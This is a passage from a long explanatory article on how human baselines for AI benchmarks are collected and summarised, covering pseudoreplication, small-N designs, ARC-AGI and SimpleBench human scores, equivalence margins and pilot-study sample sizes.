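| Cards, image, hard | 0.737 | 0.813 |

The visible history raised people's average scores from 0.900 to 0.981 on the boxes and from 0.782 to 0.838 on the cards. All the participants in the box test said the history made it substantially easier, and those who explained their errors blamed forgetting which boxes they had opened. The smaller gain on the cards makes sense because people still have to work out the rule, which the history does not contain. If participants did the sessions with history last, practice may also have contributed to the gains.

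Several models scored close to zero on the hard image-only boxes despite having the full history. Adding text to the images raised GPT-5's score from 0.631 to 0.989, although the text added no information about the boxes. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the game, while models struggle to use information they already have. The scores with history are the fairer comparison, because the scores without it make people look worse for a reason that doesn't apply to the models.

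Eleven people are enough to make the main finding about memory credible, because each run of the box test involves many guesses and gives a finely graded score, and the same people did both conditions. The average scores of a wider population are less certain, since the participants were young and reported being moderately to highly familiar with such tasks.

Haznitrama and colleagues also ranked the ten versions in the table by score for each person and each model. The typical correlation between two people's rankings was 0.787. The rankings for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar correlations with the human ranking, 0.72 and 0.79, which the researchers take as a sign of "human-like cognitive sensitivity". But people's average score was higher on every version of the box test than on any version of the card test. A ranking that put all the box versions above all the card versions, but ordered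 the versions within each test at random, would have an average correlation of about 0.73 with the human ranking. Ten versions of two tests are therefore too few to show much more than that the two models, like people, score higher on the box test.

### Counting people or counting answers

The third test is a set of matrix puzzles whose grids contain strings of characters instead of figures. The nine participants answered 15 multiple-choice items with eight options each and averaged 0.430, with a standard deviation of 0.167 between people. In another session they wrote their own answers to 15 items and averaged 0.444.

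Nine people answered 15 items each, but their 135 answers are not 135 independent pieces of evidence. Treating repeated answers from the same person or item as independent is called pseudoreplication. Barr and colleagues explain it with an invented test of two cat food recipes. A manufacturer serves both recipes every day for 28 days, using a different cat for each day of the week, and records 56 meals from seven cats. The cats eat more of the second recipe, and a standard test that treats the meals as independent gives a p-value of 0.09. But 56 meals from seven cats contain less information about cats in general than 56 meals from 56 cats.

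The published figures for the matrix test show that the interval is wider when we treat people, rather than answers, as the units. Of the 135 answers, 58 are right, and if we treat them as independent, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.35 to 0.51. With the nine people as the units, the standard error is 0.167/√9, or 0.056. Because there are only nine people, the 95% interval extends 2.31 standard errors to each side, from 0.30 to 0.56.

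GPT-5 scored 0.540 on 200 multiple-choice items of this kind. That score is above the first interval but inside the second, so whether the model appears to beat people depends on the choice of unit. The second interval is better for claims about people who did not take part. If the nine participants were equally able, luck alone would give their scores on 15 items a standard deviation of about 0.13. The observed 0.167 suggests that they also differed in ability. Their 135 answers provide about as much information as 79 independent ones.

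Even the wider interval leaves out the variation between items. If all nine people answered the same 15 items, and the items vary as much as in the earlier example, the standard error rises from 0.056 to about 0.076. GPT-5's score is also uncertain, with a Wilson interval of 0.47 to 0.61. The multiple-choice results therefore don't establish that GPT-5 does better than people like the participants. When the task was to write the answer, GPT-5 scored 0.605, just above the nine people's interval of 0.30 to 0.59, so the evidence for a difference is somewhat stronger there.

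The box test raises a similar issue. Without history, each of the 11 people played every version three times, and Haznitrama and colleagues list 33 results per version. This is fine as long as the analysis does not treat them as results from 33 different people.

They measured an intraclass correlation of 0.738 across the 66 combinations of person and version. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences rather than from changes between runs. If the correlation within a single version were this high, the 33 runs would be equivalent to only about 13 independent runs (33/(1 + 2 × 0.738)). For the hard text version, the 95% interval would widen from 0.80–0.88 to about 0.76–0.91. The true loss of precision is probably smaller, because the correlation also reflects that some versions are harder for everyone.

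The tests of the history effect are more questionable because Haznitrama and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which is meant for two separate groups, although the same people took part with and without history. For the card test, they report a p-value of 0.011 and an effect size of 0.32. These values are close to what 44 independent runs per condition would give, but each condition had four runs from each of 11 people. A better analysis would average each person's scores in each condition, then compare the two averages within each person.

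This would not necessarily weaken the conclusion. Suppose all 11 people scored higher on the boxes when they could see the history. If the history had no real effect, the chance of all 11 differing in the same direction would be 2 × 0.5^11, or about 0.001. Comparing people with themselves removes stable differences in ability, which Barr and colleagues describe as the benefit of repeated measurements. The analysis must also allow for differences in how much the history helps each person. Barr and colleagues found that models that allow only for differences in people's overall level can produce far too many false positives.

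### When a few people are enough

Psychologists have long made reliable discoveries with very few participants. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how quickly people forget by testing only himself. In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) defend small-N designs, in which a few people each complete a great many trials. They point out that vision studies often report two or three observers, some of them lab members, and that the field shows no sign of the replication failures seen in other parts of psychology.

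Their explanation is that vision researchers measure precisely. These researchers use physical quantities such as contrast and duration, and test mathematical models that predict results under many conditions. They train their observers, because people vary most when a task is new. They also adjust the stimuli so that the task is about equally difficult for everyone. Each person's data can then confirm or contradict the theory, so a study of six people amounts to six replications of the experiment.

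Smith and Little illustrate the advantage with simulated response times. Each simulated person completed 400 trials in each of four conditions, and the number of people who had the effect varied. With four people, separate analyses detected the effect more than 90% of the time in those who had it. A standard analysis of the group average did about as well when all four had the effect, but its power fell to around 30% when any of them lacked it. Adding people increased the power of the group analysis, but that analysis still couldn't show that some people had the effect and others did not.

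The argument is strong for questions about how a mental process works in an individual. For a benchmark, it supports claims such as "each of these four people got slower as the puzzles needed more moves". Smith and Little also say that larger samples are appropriate when researchers want to estimate a population average, when measuring people changes their behaviour, or when each person can supply only a little data.

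*MentisOculi* cites their paper to justify a human study with five doctoral students, two of whom were the benchmark's first authors. The benchmark has five kinds of visual puzzle, with 30 puzzles of each kind at each of five levels. The students attempted only one kind, Rush Hour, in which the player moves vehicles out of the way so that a red car can leave a car park. They were told to respond as quickly as possible within a 30-second limit.

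The study resembles a small-N design in several respects. It recorded response times as well as accuracy, and participants practised beforehand. The researchers plotted each person's results separately, and the curves were similar except at the hardest level. The number of items is also a strength. If each student attempted all 150 puzzles, the standard error of a level's average would be 0.08 under the earlier example's assumptions, compared with 0.33 for one item and three people.

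The appeal is less convincing for the claim the researchers want to make. They say they need only an upper bound on human performance, and they take the agreement between the authors and the other students as evidence that all five were close to it. But five students with similar training could get similar scores that are well below the best that people can do. Even with 30 puzzles per level, two people's scores would have to differ by about 25 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the students could differ in ability despite their similar curves.

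The time limit is a bigger problem. People solved more than 60% of the hardest puzzles within 30 seconds, and some would presumably have solved more with five minutes, so the result is a lower limit on what these students could do. It is still enough to show that people did better than Gemini 3, which did only about as well as the students would have done with a limit of five to ten seconds. It doesn't show how people would do on the other four kinds of puzzle.

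Small-N studies use few people but usually need many items, so the small-N defence applies even less to a pilot with one trial per level. After 400 trials with a success rate of 60%, we know a person's own rate to within about five percentage points. After one trial, we know only whether the person passed or failed, so no individual's results can show how performance changes with difficulty. Giving three people the same item doesn't replicate a result about the level three times, because any oddity of the item affects all three. An exposure limit also prevents, by design, the practice that makes small-N measurements stable.

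Developers could run such a study for a single format with four people, each attempting 30 puzzles at each of five levels. This would take up to 75 minutes per person at 30 seconds per puzzle. On the assumptions above, the standard error for each level would be 0.09. A study with ten puzzles per level, three people per puzzle and only one puzzle per person would need 150 people, and its standard error for each level would be 0.10. The four-person study would give a baseline for practised players, which would represent a wider population only as well as those four people do.

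## Turning a few people's results into one human score

After collecting people's answers, researchers usually want one human score to compare with the models' scores. The same answers can give very different scores, depending on how the researchers combine them and which items they keep.

### Averages, medians and best attempts

The mean estimates what another person from the same group would score on average. Adding people makes it more precise but doesn't tend to raise or lower it. *ABC-Bench* uses the mean score of its biologists as its human baseline and averages each model's score over ten runs, so both figures describe typical performance.

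When some items have more answers than others, there are two ways to calculate the mean. Suppose two people try one item and both solve it, while ten people try another and four solve it. Pooling the answers gives 6 out of 12, or 50%. Averaging the two items' success rates gives 70%. Pooling gives more weight to the items that more people tried.

The median is the middle person's score, so one odd result hardly affects it. If five people score 84%, 82%, 80%, 78% and 20%, the mean is 69% and the median is 80%. Discounting the low score is an advantage if the fifth person misread the instructions, but a drawback if a fifth of the population really finds the test that hard. The median is also slightly less precise than the mean when scores follow a bell curve. With three people, its standard error is about 16% larger.

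*TasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how people rate foods, uses the median score of 627 untrained tasters. Each taster's score is how often they ranked two products in the same order as the average of the other tasters. The median was 65.0%, and the middle half of tasters scored between 50% and 75%. The best model scored 66.1% on the kinds of pairs that the tasters had ranked, and 68.3% on all pairs. Comparing 68.3% with the tasters' 65.0% would have tripled the model's lead, from 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points, only because the model had also been tested on other pairs. The benchmark also expresses the model's accuracy as a number of people. On all pairs, the model did about as well as the combined ratings of two tasters.

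Other summaries rise with the number of participants. Suppose each person has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 items, independently of everyone else.

| Expected human score | 2 people | 3 people | 5 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or median score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Best participant | 56% | 59% | 63% | 67% |
| Best attempt on each item | 75% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Items solved by at least two people | 25% | 50% | 81% | 99% |

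When participants are equally able, the best one's lead is pure luck. Scoring the best attempt on each item combines different people's successes. If two people each have an independent 50% chance of solving each item, both will fail on a quarter of the items on average, so their expected combined score is 75%, even though each is expected to solve only half.

Real people tend to fail the same items, so their combined score rises more slowly than in the table. On a set of Dutch word puzzles, people averaged 54%, and 78.5% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the three people who tried them. That figure would have been 90% if the puzzles had been equally hard and the answers independent. On the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, crowd workers averaged 64%, but 99% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the ten workers assigned to them.

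### The best expert as a baseline

*TasteVal*, which tests judgement in designing AI experiments, uses the best expert attempt on each task as its baseline. Each of the eight tasks was tried by at least two of the 24 experts, and by three on average. Each model made six attempts per task, and its score is the average over all of them.

The score is a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given result divided by the time the model needed to reach it. That result is the final result of whichever did worse. If the expert needed 40 hours on a graphics processor and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

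This comparison favours the experts, because it sets their best attempt against the model's average one. Opus 5.5 still came out ahead, which is stronger evidence than a lead over the average expert would be. But the size of the lead depends on how many experts took part. If experts' efficiency typically varied by a factor of two, the best of three would be about 1.8 times as efficient as a typical expert, and the best of ten about 2.9 times. A model 2.3 times as efficient as the best of three would then be about 4.1 times as efficient as a typical expert, but only about 1.4 times as efficient as the best of ten.

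The published interval leaves out uncertainty in the expert baseline because it comes from resampling only the tasks and the model's runs. The tasks are the larger known source of error, since a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude from task to task.

A cost comparison might need a different summary. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary and computing, while a run of Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the price of one expert attempt, a laboratory could run the model about 32 times and keep the best result, if it could reliably tell which one was best.

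### What 100% means on ARC-AGI-2

The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark has an official human score of 100%. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to one or more test grids. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that 407 people tried candidate tasks in 90-minute sessions. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, and 8,277 of those attempts (62%) succeeded.

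A candidate task stayed in only if at least two people had each solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. Nearly a third of the candidates had several test grids, so one of these could pass this stage without anyone solving all of it. In a final check, two testers completed each task in the evaluation sets. The official 100% therefore means that at least two people solved each task, not that any one person solved them all or that a typical person would.

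The 98% listed for people on ARC-AGI-1 is the higher of two individual scores, according to a critical post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. Two people attempted the private tasks, scoring 97% and 98%, and together they solved all 100. Descriptions of the 98% as a two-solver figure therefore appear to be mistaken. The human score on ARC-AGI-2 is calculated differently, and would probably be well under 100% if it were calculated the same way as on ARC-AGI-1.

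The post puts the average person's score at 53% or lower on the 120 semi-private tasks, which are used for the model leaderboard. A chart in the technical paper suggests that about 4.8 people solved each of these tasks, and the launch announcement said that nine or ten people had tried each task on average. Dividing 4.8 by nine gives 53%, and dividing by ten gives 48%.

The number of people who tried each task is uncertain, however. Chollet and colleagues say that it ranged from two to ten, and 13,405 attempts at 1,848 grids average only 7.3 per grid. With 7.3 people per task, 4.8 solvers would be 66%. That average includes tasks that the organisers later discarded, so it may not apply to the semi-private set. The average person's score is unlikely to be much below 48%, because no task had more than ten testers, but it could be well above 53%. The organisers matched their public, semi-private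 and private evaluation sets to within one percentage point of average human accuracy, so counting attempts in the published data for the public set could show what the average person scored.

| Human score on ARC-AGI-2 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 48% to 53% | average person on semi-private tasks, if nine or ten people tried each |
| 62% | attempts that succeeded, over all candidate test grids |
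| 66% | attempts that succeeded, over test grids in the final tasks |
| 75% | success rate averaged over the final tasks |
| 100% | final tasks that at least two people solved |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%. The post concluded that the model had overtaken the average person, but its score was still below every other human score in the table. A version of Google's Gemini Deep Think later reached 85%, higher than every human score except the 100%.

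The post suggests that so many people failed because some tasks have several equally valid answers or because the intended rule is hard to spot. Most tasks can't have several equally valid answers, because a solver guessing between two would get only about half of them right, and Gemini got 85%. Pay may also have contributed. People earned $5 for each task they solved in a fixed time, so it made sense to skip a hard task and look for an easier one.

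### Keeping only the items that people solve

If organisers remove every task that fewer than two people solved, 100% of the remaining tasks will have at least two solvers, whatever the results of the human test. The figure shows that each task is solvable, but not how many people could solve it.

Whether a task passes also depends on luck. If ten people try a task that a share p of the population can solve, the chance that at least two succeed is

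1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9

The table gives this chance together with those for looser and stricter rules.

| True solve rate | At least 1 of 10 | At least 2 of 10 | At least 3 of 10 | At least 5 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 89% | 62% | 32% | 3% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 62% |

A task that only one person in ten can solve has a 26% chance of passing the two-solver rule. If many such tasks are written, about a quarter will end up in a benchmark that its developers describe as solvable by people. Requiring five solvers would exclude nearly all of these tasks, but it would also reject more than a third of the tasks that half the population can solve.

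The tasks that pass also look easier than they are, because the rule drops any task that fewer than two of the ten people solved. Tasks with a true solve rate of 10% that pass have 2.3 solvers on average, so their measured solve rate averages 23%, more than twice the true rate.

For example, a developer might write 100 tasks, 20 each with true solve rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%, for an average of 33%. About 59 tasks pass the two-solver rule. Their true average is 49% because the rule removes most of the hardest tasks, so the final benchmark really is easier for people than the original pool. But scoring the remaining tasks with the same answers used to select them gives an average of 52%. Testing those tasks on new people would remove this three-point bias.

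The number of rejected items helps show how strongly selection has shaped a benchmark. The post on ARC-AGI-2 reports over 300 candidates that fewer than two people had solved. For the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, the organisers tested 414 candidates and released 135, although they may have dropped some for reasons other than difficulty.

### First-time players on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 organisers tested members of the public in San Francisco and allowed them one attempt at each game. A session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for each game completed. Some people rushed through the games and abandoned the hard ones, as the payment scheme encouraged them to do. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), excludes their sessions, which probably raises the human success rate.

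The two published participant totals differ. The technical paper reports 486 people, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. The gap could come from the excluded sessions or from a different cut-off date, but neither source explains it. The solve counts for individual games don't depend on which total is right.

The paper says that exactly ten people tried each game, but only five of the 25 public games have ten recorded plays. The others have between 11 and 54. Across all games, players finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. The average of the per-game rates is higher, at 45%, because the game with 54 plays was harder than most and lowers the pooled rate.

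Completion rates varied widely between games. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. The Wilson intervals are 72% to 100% and 4% to 40%, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. But bp35 looks much easier if partial progress counts. Its ten best players completed an average of 7.7 of its nine levels, and four of them failed only the last one.

ARC-AGI-3 scores models mainly on efficiency. For each level a model completes, the formula divides a human baseline number of actions by the model's number and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight.

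ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's result on each level as the human baseline, then switched to the median. It says the main reason was luck. On at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution, so the baseline partly reflected who had guessed well. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, because a player who beat the baseline on almost every level could still score below 100% overall after one weak level. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

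The new baseline is the median result among only the people who completed the level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* specifies the upper median, which is third place when four or five people finish. Only two of the 14 players completed the last level of bp35, so the baseline there is the second-place result, as it was under the old rule. On r11l, it is the sixth-place result out of ten. The baseline is therefore an exceptional player's result on the hardest levels and an ordinary player's result on the easiest.

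A score of 100% is well above what an average person would get. A player who stops early can earn at most the weight of the completed levels. In a game with six levels, stopping after three gives at most (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. The records show how far every player got in the five public games with exactly ten plays. Even if everyone had matched the yardstick on each level they completed, the average score in those games would have been 67%. The average is probably lower in the private games, which are harder.

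Critics also object that squaring the ratio makes slow solutions look almost like failures, and that the caps leave little room to show how far a model exceeds people. The first objection matters less than it seems for the models available when the benchmark came out in March 2026. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The organisers stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any level it completed was worth at least (1/5)², or 4%. A total of 0.50% therefore means that the completed levels carried at most an eighth of the weight. The model failed most of the benchmark and would still have scored low under a gentler formula.

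Six months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% for the model. According to Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, the model used fewer actions than the human yardstick on 96% of levels, which he called "effectively reaching human parity". That understates the model's lead over an average first-time player, since more than half of the plays on the easier public games ended before the last level. The median yardstick doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra also beats the best human players.

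### Nine people on SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems with six answer options each. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%, and the benchmark became known for people beating every model on it. In November 2025, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 76.4%. Claude Fable reached 81.9% in June 2026, just short of the human average.

A September 2026 leaderboard summary from the browser company Tabbit lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%, on either side of the human score. Tabbit labels these figures as unverified.

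According to Tabbit, each of the nine people answered 25 randomly chosen questions, for 225 answers in total. That can't be quite right, because no whole number of correct answers out of 225 gives the reported 83.7% (188 gives 83.6% and 189 gives 84.0%). Someone may have answered a few more or fewer questions. Tabbit also says the nine covered the full set, whereas Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* says they answered only some of its 213 questions. If each person had drawn 25 questions independently, the group would have seen about 144 different ones.

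If the answers, about 225 in all, are treated as independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the human score is 78% to 88%. This is probably too narrow, because people differ in ability. The website gives only the average, so the spread among the nine participants' scores is unknown. If their scores had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an interval based on nine people would run from 76% to 91%. Both intervals include the scores of Fable and Fable 5.1, so the data don't show whether people similar to the participants do better or worse than either model.

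### Why "no significant difference" is not "equal"

People scored 1.8 percentage points higher than Fable. If all the human answers are independent and the questions are a random sample of their kind, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −5 to +9 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant, but it also includes a nine-point lead for people, which would be substantial. A very small pilot will rarely find a significant difference even when the true gap is large, so researchers can't use the lack of one as evidence that a model matches people.

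To support a claim of equality, researchers first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then compute a 90% interval for the difference and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The level is 90% because the method combines two tests, one for each direction, each with a 5% risk of error. For people and Fable, the 90% interval is about −4 to +8 points, which would establish equivalence with a margin of ten points but not five.

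The margin should depend on the purpose of the comparison. A developer deciding whether a benchmark is still worth running might accept five points. A company replacing human checkers with a model might accept only one, since each point is another mistake in every 100 cases. A ten-point margin would be too wide for SimpleBench, because Gemini 3 Pro's deficit of 7.3 points in November 2025 would have been small enough to ignore. Researchers need to set the margin before they see the results, or they can widen it until the interval fits.

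Showing that a model and people score nearly the same requires many answers when the allowed difference is small. Suppose a model and the human population have the same true score on the 213 SimpleBench questions, and researchers want an 80% chance of showing that the two scores are within five points of each other. If they know the model's score precisely and each person answers 25 questions, they need about 19 people if everyone has the same ability, or about 40 if people's true scores have a standard deviation of eight points.

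Researchers often want to claim only that a model is at least as good as people, which requires a margin only for how much worse the model could be. Fable 5.1's reported score is 2.9 points above the human average. If that score is correct and the human answers are independent, the lower 95% bound on the difference is about −3 points. The data would then support the claim that Fable 5.1 is no more than five points worse than people like the nine participants, but not that it is better.

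## Reporting a pilot and deciding whether to enlarge it

A pilot is usually too small to show that a model matches people, but it can find faults in the items and the procedure. If a fault trips up a share q of people, the chance that it affects at least one of n participants is

1 − (1 − q)^n

| Share of people affected | 3 people | 5 people | 10 people | 15 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 79% |
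| 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the 15-item example with a limit of one item per format, all 15 volunteers see each format, but only three see each item. A button that confuses one person in ten has a 79% chance of confusing at least one volunteer, compared with 27% for an ambiguous phrase in a single item that confuses people at the same rate.

Researchers can overlook a fault even when it affects a participant. For example, a participant who misreads a question usually gives a wrong answer, which looks the same as a failure to solve it. Having participants briefly explain their answers in writing helps researchers tell the two apart.

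### Faults that published pilots found

Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested how well people and models reason about what others think and feel. Their benchmark has seven short stories with 20 true-or-false statements each. In the pilot, 1,440 people judged one statement each, which gave about ten answers per statement.

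The first fault was in the procedure. The instructions asked participants to read a story of about 200 words twice, but the first 50 had a median response time of only one minute. The researchers then disabled the "Next" button for 60 seconds for the other 1,390 and kept this delay in the main study.

The researchers also found 17 statements on which people did poorly. After rereading these and the participants' written comments, they judged that ambiguity could explain 15 of them, and reworded 14 statements and one story. The comments on the other two suggested that people had not paid attention, so the researchers left those statements unchanged.

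Low scores alone would not have reliably identified badly worded statements. If each statement had a 90% chance of being judged correctly by any one person, about ten of the 140 would still get seven or fewer right answers out of ten. The comments helped to distinguish bad wording from chance, although anyone who searches a low-scoring statement for ambiguity will often find some. A fairer check would include some statements that people got right and hide the scores from the person looking for ambiguity.

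Models should also be tested on the corrected wording. During their analysis, Street and colleagues found small differences between the human and model versions in 16 of 560 cases. Excluding these cases did not change their conclusions.

*AwarenessBench* ran a pilot with three participants to check the completion time and the clarity of the items. All three got everything right on two tests, one about recognising one's own writing and one about recognising misuse. The developers dropped both tests from the human study and fixed the human score on them at 100%.

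Dropping the two tests saved time, but the fixed score is an assumption about 36 people who never took them. If the human scores follow the benchmark's usual weighting, those tests supply almost 19 points of the overall score. The engineers, the best human group, averaged 66.7 overall, and the best model scored 66.8. If the engineers' true score on the two tests were 90%, their average would fall by almost two points, far more than the 0.1-point gap between them and the model.

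In the *MANBench* pilot, five university students answered the questions and commented on their clarity. The developers ranked the questions by difficulty using the students' accuracy and response times, then used the ranking to divide the questions among 575 people in the main study. With only five answers per question, the results depend heavily on chance, as the developers conceded. If 80% of people can solve one question and 60% can solve another, the harder question will get at least as many correct answers as the easier one 36% of the time.

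Errors in the pilot's ranking probably did little damage, because each of the ten parts had about 131 questions and many of the errors would cancel out. The ranking would be much less reliable for labelling individual questions as easy or hard. The main study had about 57 people per part, so its results could replace the pilot's ranking.

### What medical researchers have learned about pilots

Medical researchers often run a pilot before an expensive trial. According to *A tutorial on pilot studies*, a pilot should focus mainly on feasibility, but many reports wrongly emphasise statistical significance. It adds that most pilot projects submitted to one research ethics board had no clear feasibility aims, analysis plan or criteria for success. To assess feasibility, a benchmark pilot might check whether people finish the session, how long each item takes and whether the software records every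 answer.

*CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) is the official reporting guideline for pilot trials. It covers randomised studies that try out all or part of a future trial on a smaller scale, whatever the researchers call them. One item it adds to the standard checklist concerns criteria, set in advance, for deciding whether to go on to the full trial (*A randomised feasibility trial of an employer-based intervention*). Benchmark developers can also set such criteria in advance, even though a human baseline is not a randomised trial.

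*Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* criticises calling a study a "pilot" only because it is small, when there is no clear intention of running a main study. Benchmark papers can have the same problem. If nobody plans a larger study, readers should judge the small one as the final evidence.

Medical guidance also includes rules of thumb for a pilot's sample size. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* describes a widely cited rule of 12 participants per group and a common recommendation of 30 to 50 for testing a questionnaire's reliability. *Does improving indoor air quality lessen symptoms associated with chemical intolerance?* cites advice to use 20 to 30 people, with a minimum of 12.

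The rule of 12 is for estimating how much a measurement varies. If scores follow a bell curve, 12 people give a 95% interval for the standard deviation that runs from 0.7 to 1.7 times the observed value. With three people, the interval runs from 0.5 to 6.3 times that value. Twelve people can therefore give a rough idea of how much participants' total scores vary on a test with many items. The rule does not imply that 12 right-or-wrong answers are enough for a single item.

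### The danger of planning from a pilot's effect size

Researchers who plan a larger study need to know how big a difference it should be able to detect. This is often expressed as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, calls pilots "next to worthless" for estimating it. In his example, older adults know more words than younger adults across many studies, but studies with about 20 people found anything from a large advantage for the young (d = −1.5) to an even larger one for the old (d = 2.5).

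A small pilot can also exaggerate the gap between difficulty levels. Suppose people solve 60% of items at one level and 45% at the next, and a pilot collects ten independent answers at each. About 18% of such pilots will show a gap of 40 percentage points or more. Researchers who believed a 40-point gap would plan for about 20 answers per level, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Since the true gap is 15 points, their study would have only a 16% chance of a significant result. They would need about 170 answers per level to raise that chance to 80%.

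Some medical researchers still follow the practice, which *A Step-by-Step Process on Sample Size Determination for Medical Research* calls controversial. The protocol in *Effect of bottled fluoridated water to prevent dental caries in primary teeth* sets three rules in advance. If the pilot shows no benefit and had no serious flaws, there will be no full trial. If even an optimistic limit on the benefit is too small to matter for public health, a full trial is probably unjustified. Otherwise, the full trial goes ahead, with its size based on the pilot's estimate. Setting the rules beforehand is good practice, but the last one relies on the kind of estimate that Brysbaert warns about.

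*Interactive Internet-Based Motivational Interviewing Training for HIV Counseling Support Staff* describes a safer plan, in which researchers choose, on clinical grounds, the smallest benefit that would matter to patients and use the pilot only to check that such a benefit is still plausible. For quantities such as the standard deviation, they plan with a cautious limit instead of the pilot's best estimate.

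Benchmark developers can choose the size of a larger study using an upper confidence limit for the standard deviation instead of the pilot's estimate. Suppose the total scores of 12 people in a pilot have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If that estimate were exact, 35 people would be enough to estimate the average to within five points. But the upper limit of a one-sided 90% interval for the standard deviation is 21 points, which would require about 70 people.

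### How many answers the next study needs

For a score based on right-or-wrong answers, the number of independent answers needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus m is about

(1.96/m)² × p(1 − p)

where p is the expected success rate. The number is highest when p is 50%. An interval of plus or minus ten percentage points then takes about 96 answers. Plus or minus five points takes 384, because halving the width quadruples the number.

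Answers from the same person are not independent, so researchers need more of them. If each person answers ten items and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, the number of answers needed rises from 96 to 96 × (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 182, which requires 19 people.

A pilot with few items needs even more people. The table shows how many are needed to estimate a level's average to within ten points if each person gives one answer. It uses the variance formula and the example from the discussion of item numbers, in which people solve 60% of a level's items on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between items and 15 between people.

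| Items at the level | People needed |
|---|---|
| 93, a new one for each person | 93 |
| 30 | 158 |
| 20 | 332 |
| 16 | about 1,940 |
| 15 or fewer | no number is enough |

If each person answers five of the 30 items, 46 people are enough, but most of their answers will come after some practice with the format.

The cost of a larger study also depends on what the developers want to claim. In the 15-item example, suppose each person still answers only one item per format. To measure every level to within ten points, the developers would need 30 items per level and 790 people, since each person can contribute to only one level of each format. To measure only a format's average over its five levels, they would need six items per level and about 160 people. Many developers could afford only the second study.

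### Why one study plans for 13 people and another keeps 104

A power calculation can justify a very small sample if researchers assume a large effect. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared how people and models played rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents. They calculated that 13 participants per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a large difference between groups, but their comparison used 172 people.

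The number of people needed depends largely on the assumed effect size, d. A simple comparison of two separate groups needs 26 people per group if d is 0.8 (conventionally a large effect), 100 if it is 0.4, and 394 if it is 0.2. Brysbaert recommends 0.4 as a first estimate of the smallest effect worth looking for in psychology.

For another game in the same study, Sohail and colleagues again planned to detect large effects, using 67 people and 100 runs of GPT-5. The model earned slightly less than people did, with a standardised difference of −0.26 and a 95% interval from −0.57 to 0.05. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval is compatible with a moderate human advantage. To detect a difference of 0.26 reliably, the study would have needed about 230 people and 230 runs.

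Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, needed far more data because they wanted to know which solutions people and models choose when a puzzle has between three and eight correct ones. In the main study, 104 people attempted 100 puzzles each. Of the 10,400 attempts, 9,409 (90.5%) were correct, or about 94 per puzzle. If 20% of a puzzle's correct answers use a particular solution, the 95% interval for that share is about plus or minus eight percentage points. With three answers per puzzle, they would have learned almost nothing about how people choose among five solutions.

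The 90.5% would still be a poor baseline for newcomers. People could submit up to four answers per puzzle and learned when one was wrong, while the models answered once without feedback. Participants also had plenty of practice by the hundredth puzzle. Of the 162 people recruited, 112 finished and 104 remained after exclusions, whose criteria included a limit on bad responses. If the eight excluded finishers had each solved 60% of the puzzles, including them would lower the average to 88.3%.

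Wang and colleagues also did not account for the correlation between answers from the same person. If all 10,400 answers were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would be plus or minus 0.6 points. If people's true scores had a standard deviation of eight points, the interval would be about plus or minus 1.6 points, even with the same puzzles.

### Setting the rule for adding people

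Researchers who add participants only when they dislike a result bias their scores. Suppose half the population can solve each item, and the researchers start with three people per item. If fewer than two succeed, they test three more and combine all six results. The success rates they report will average 56% instead of 50%, because they never add participants to items that scored high by chance.

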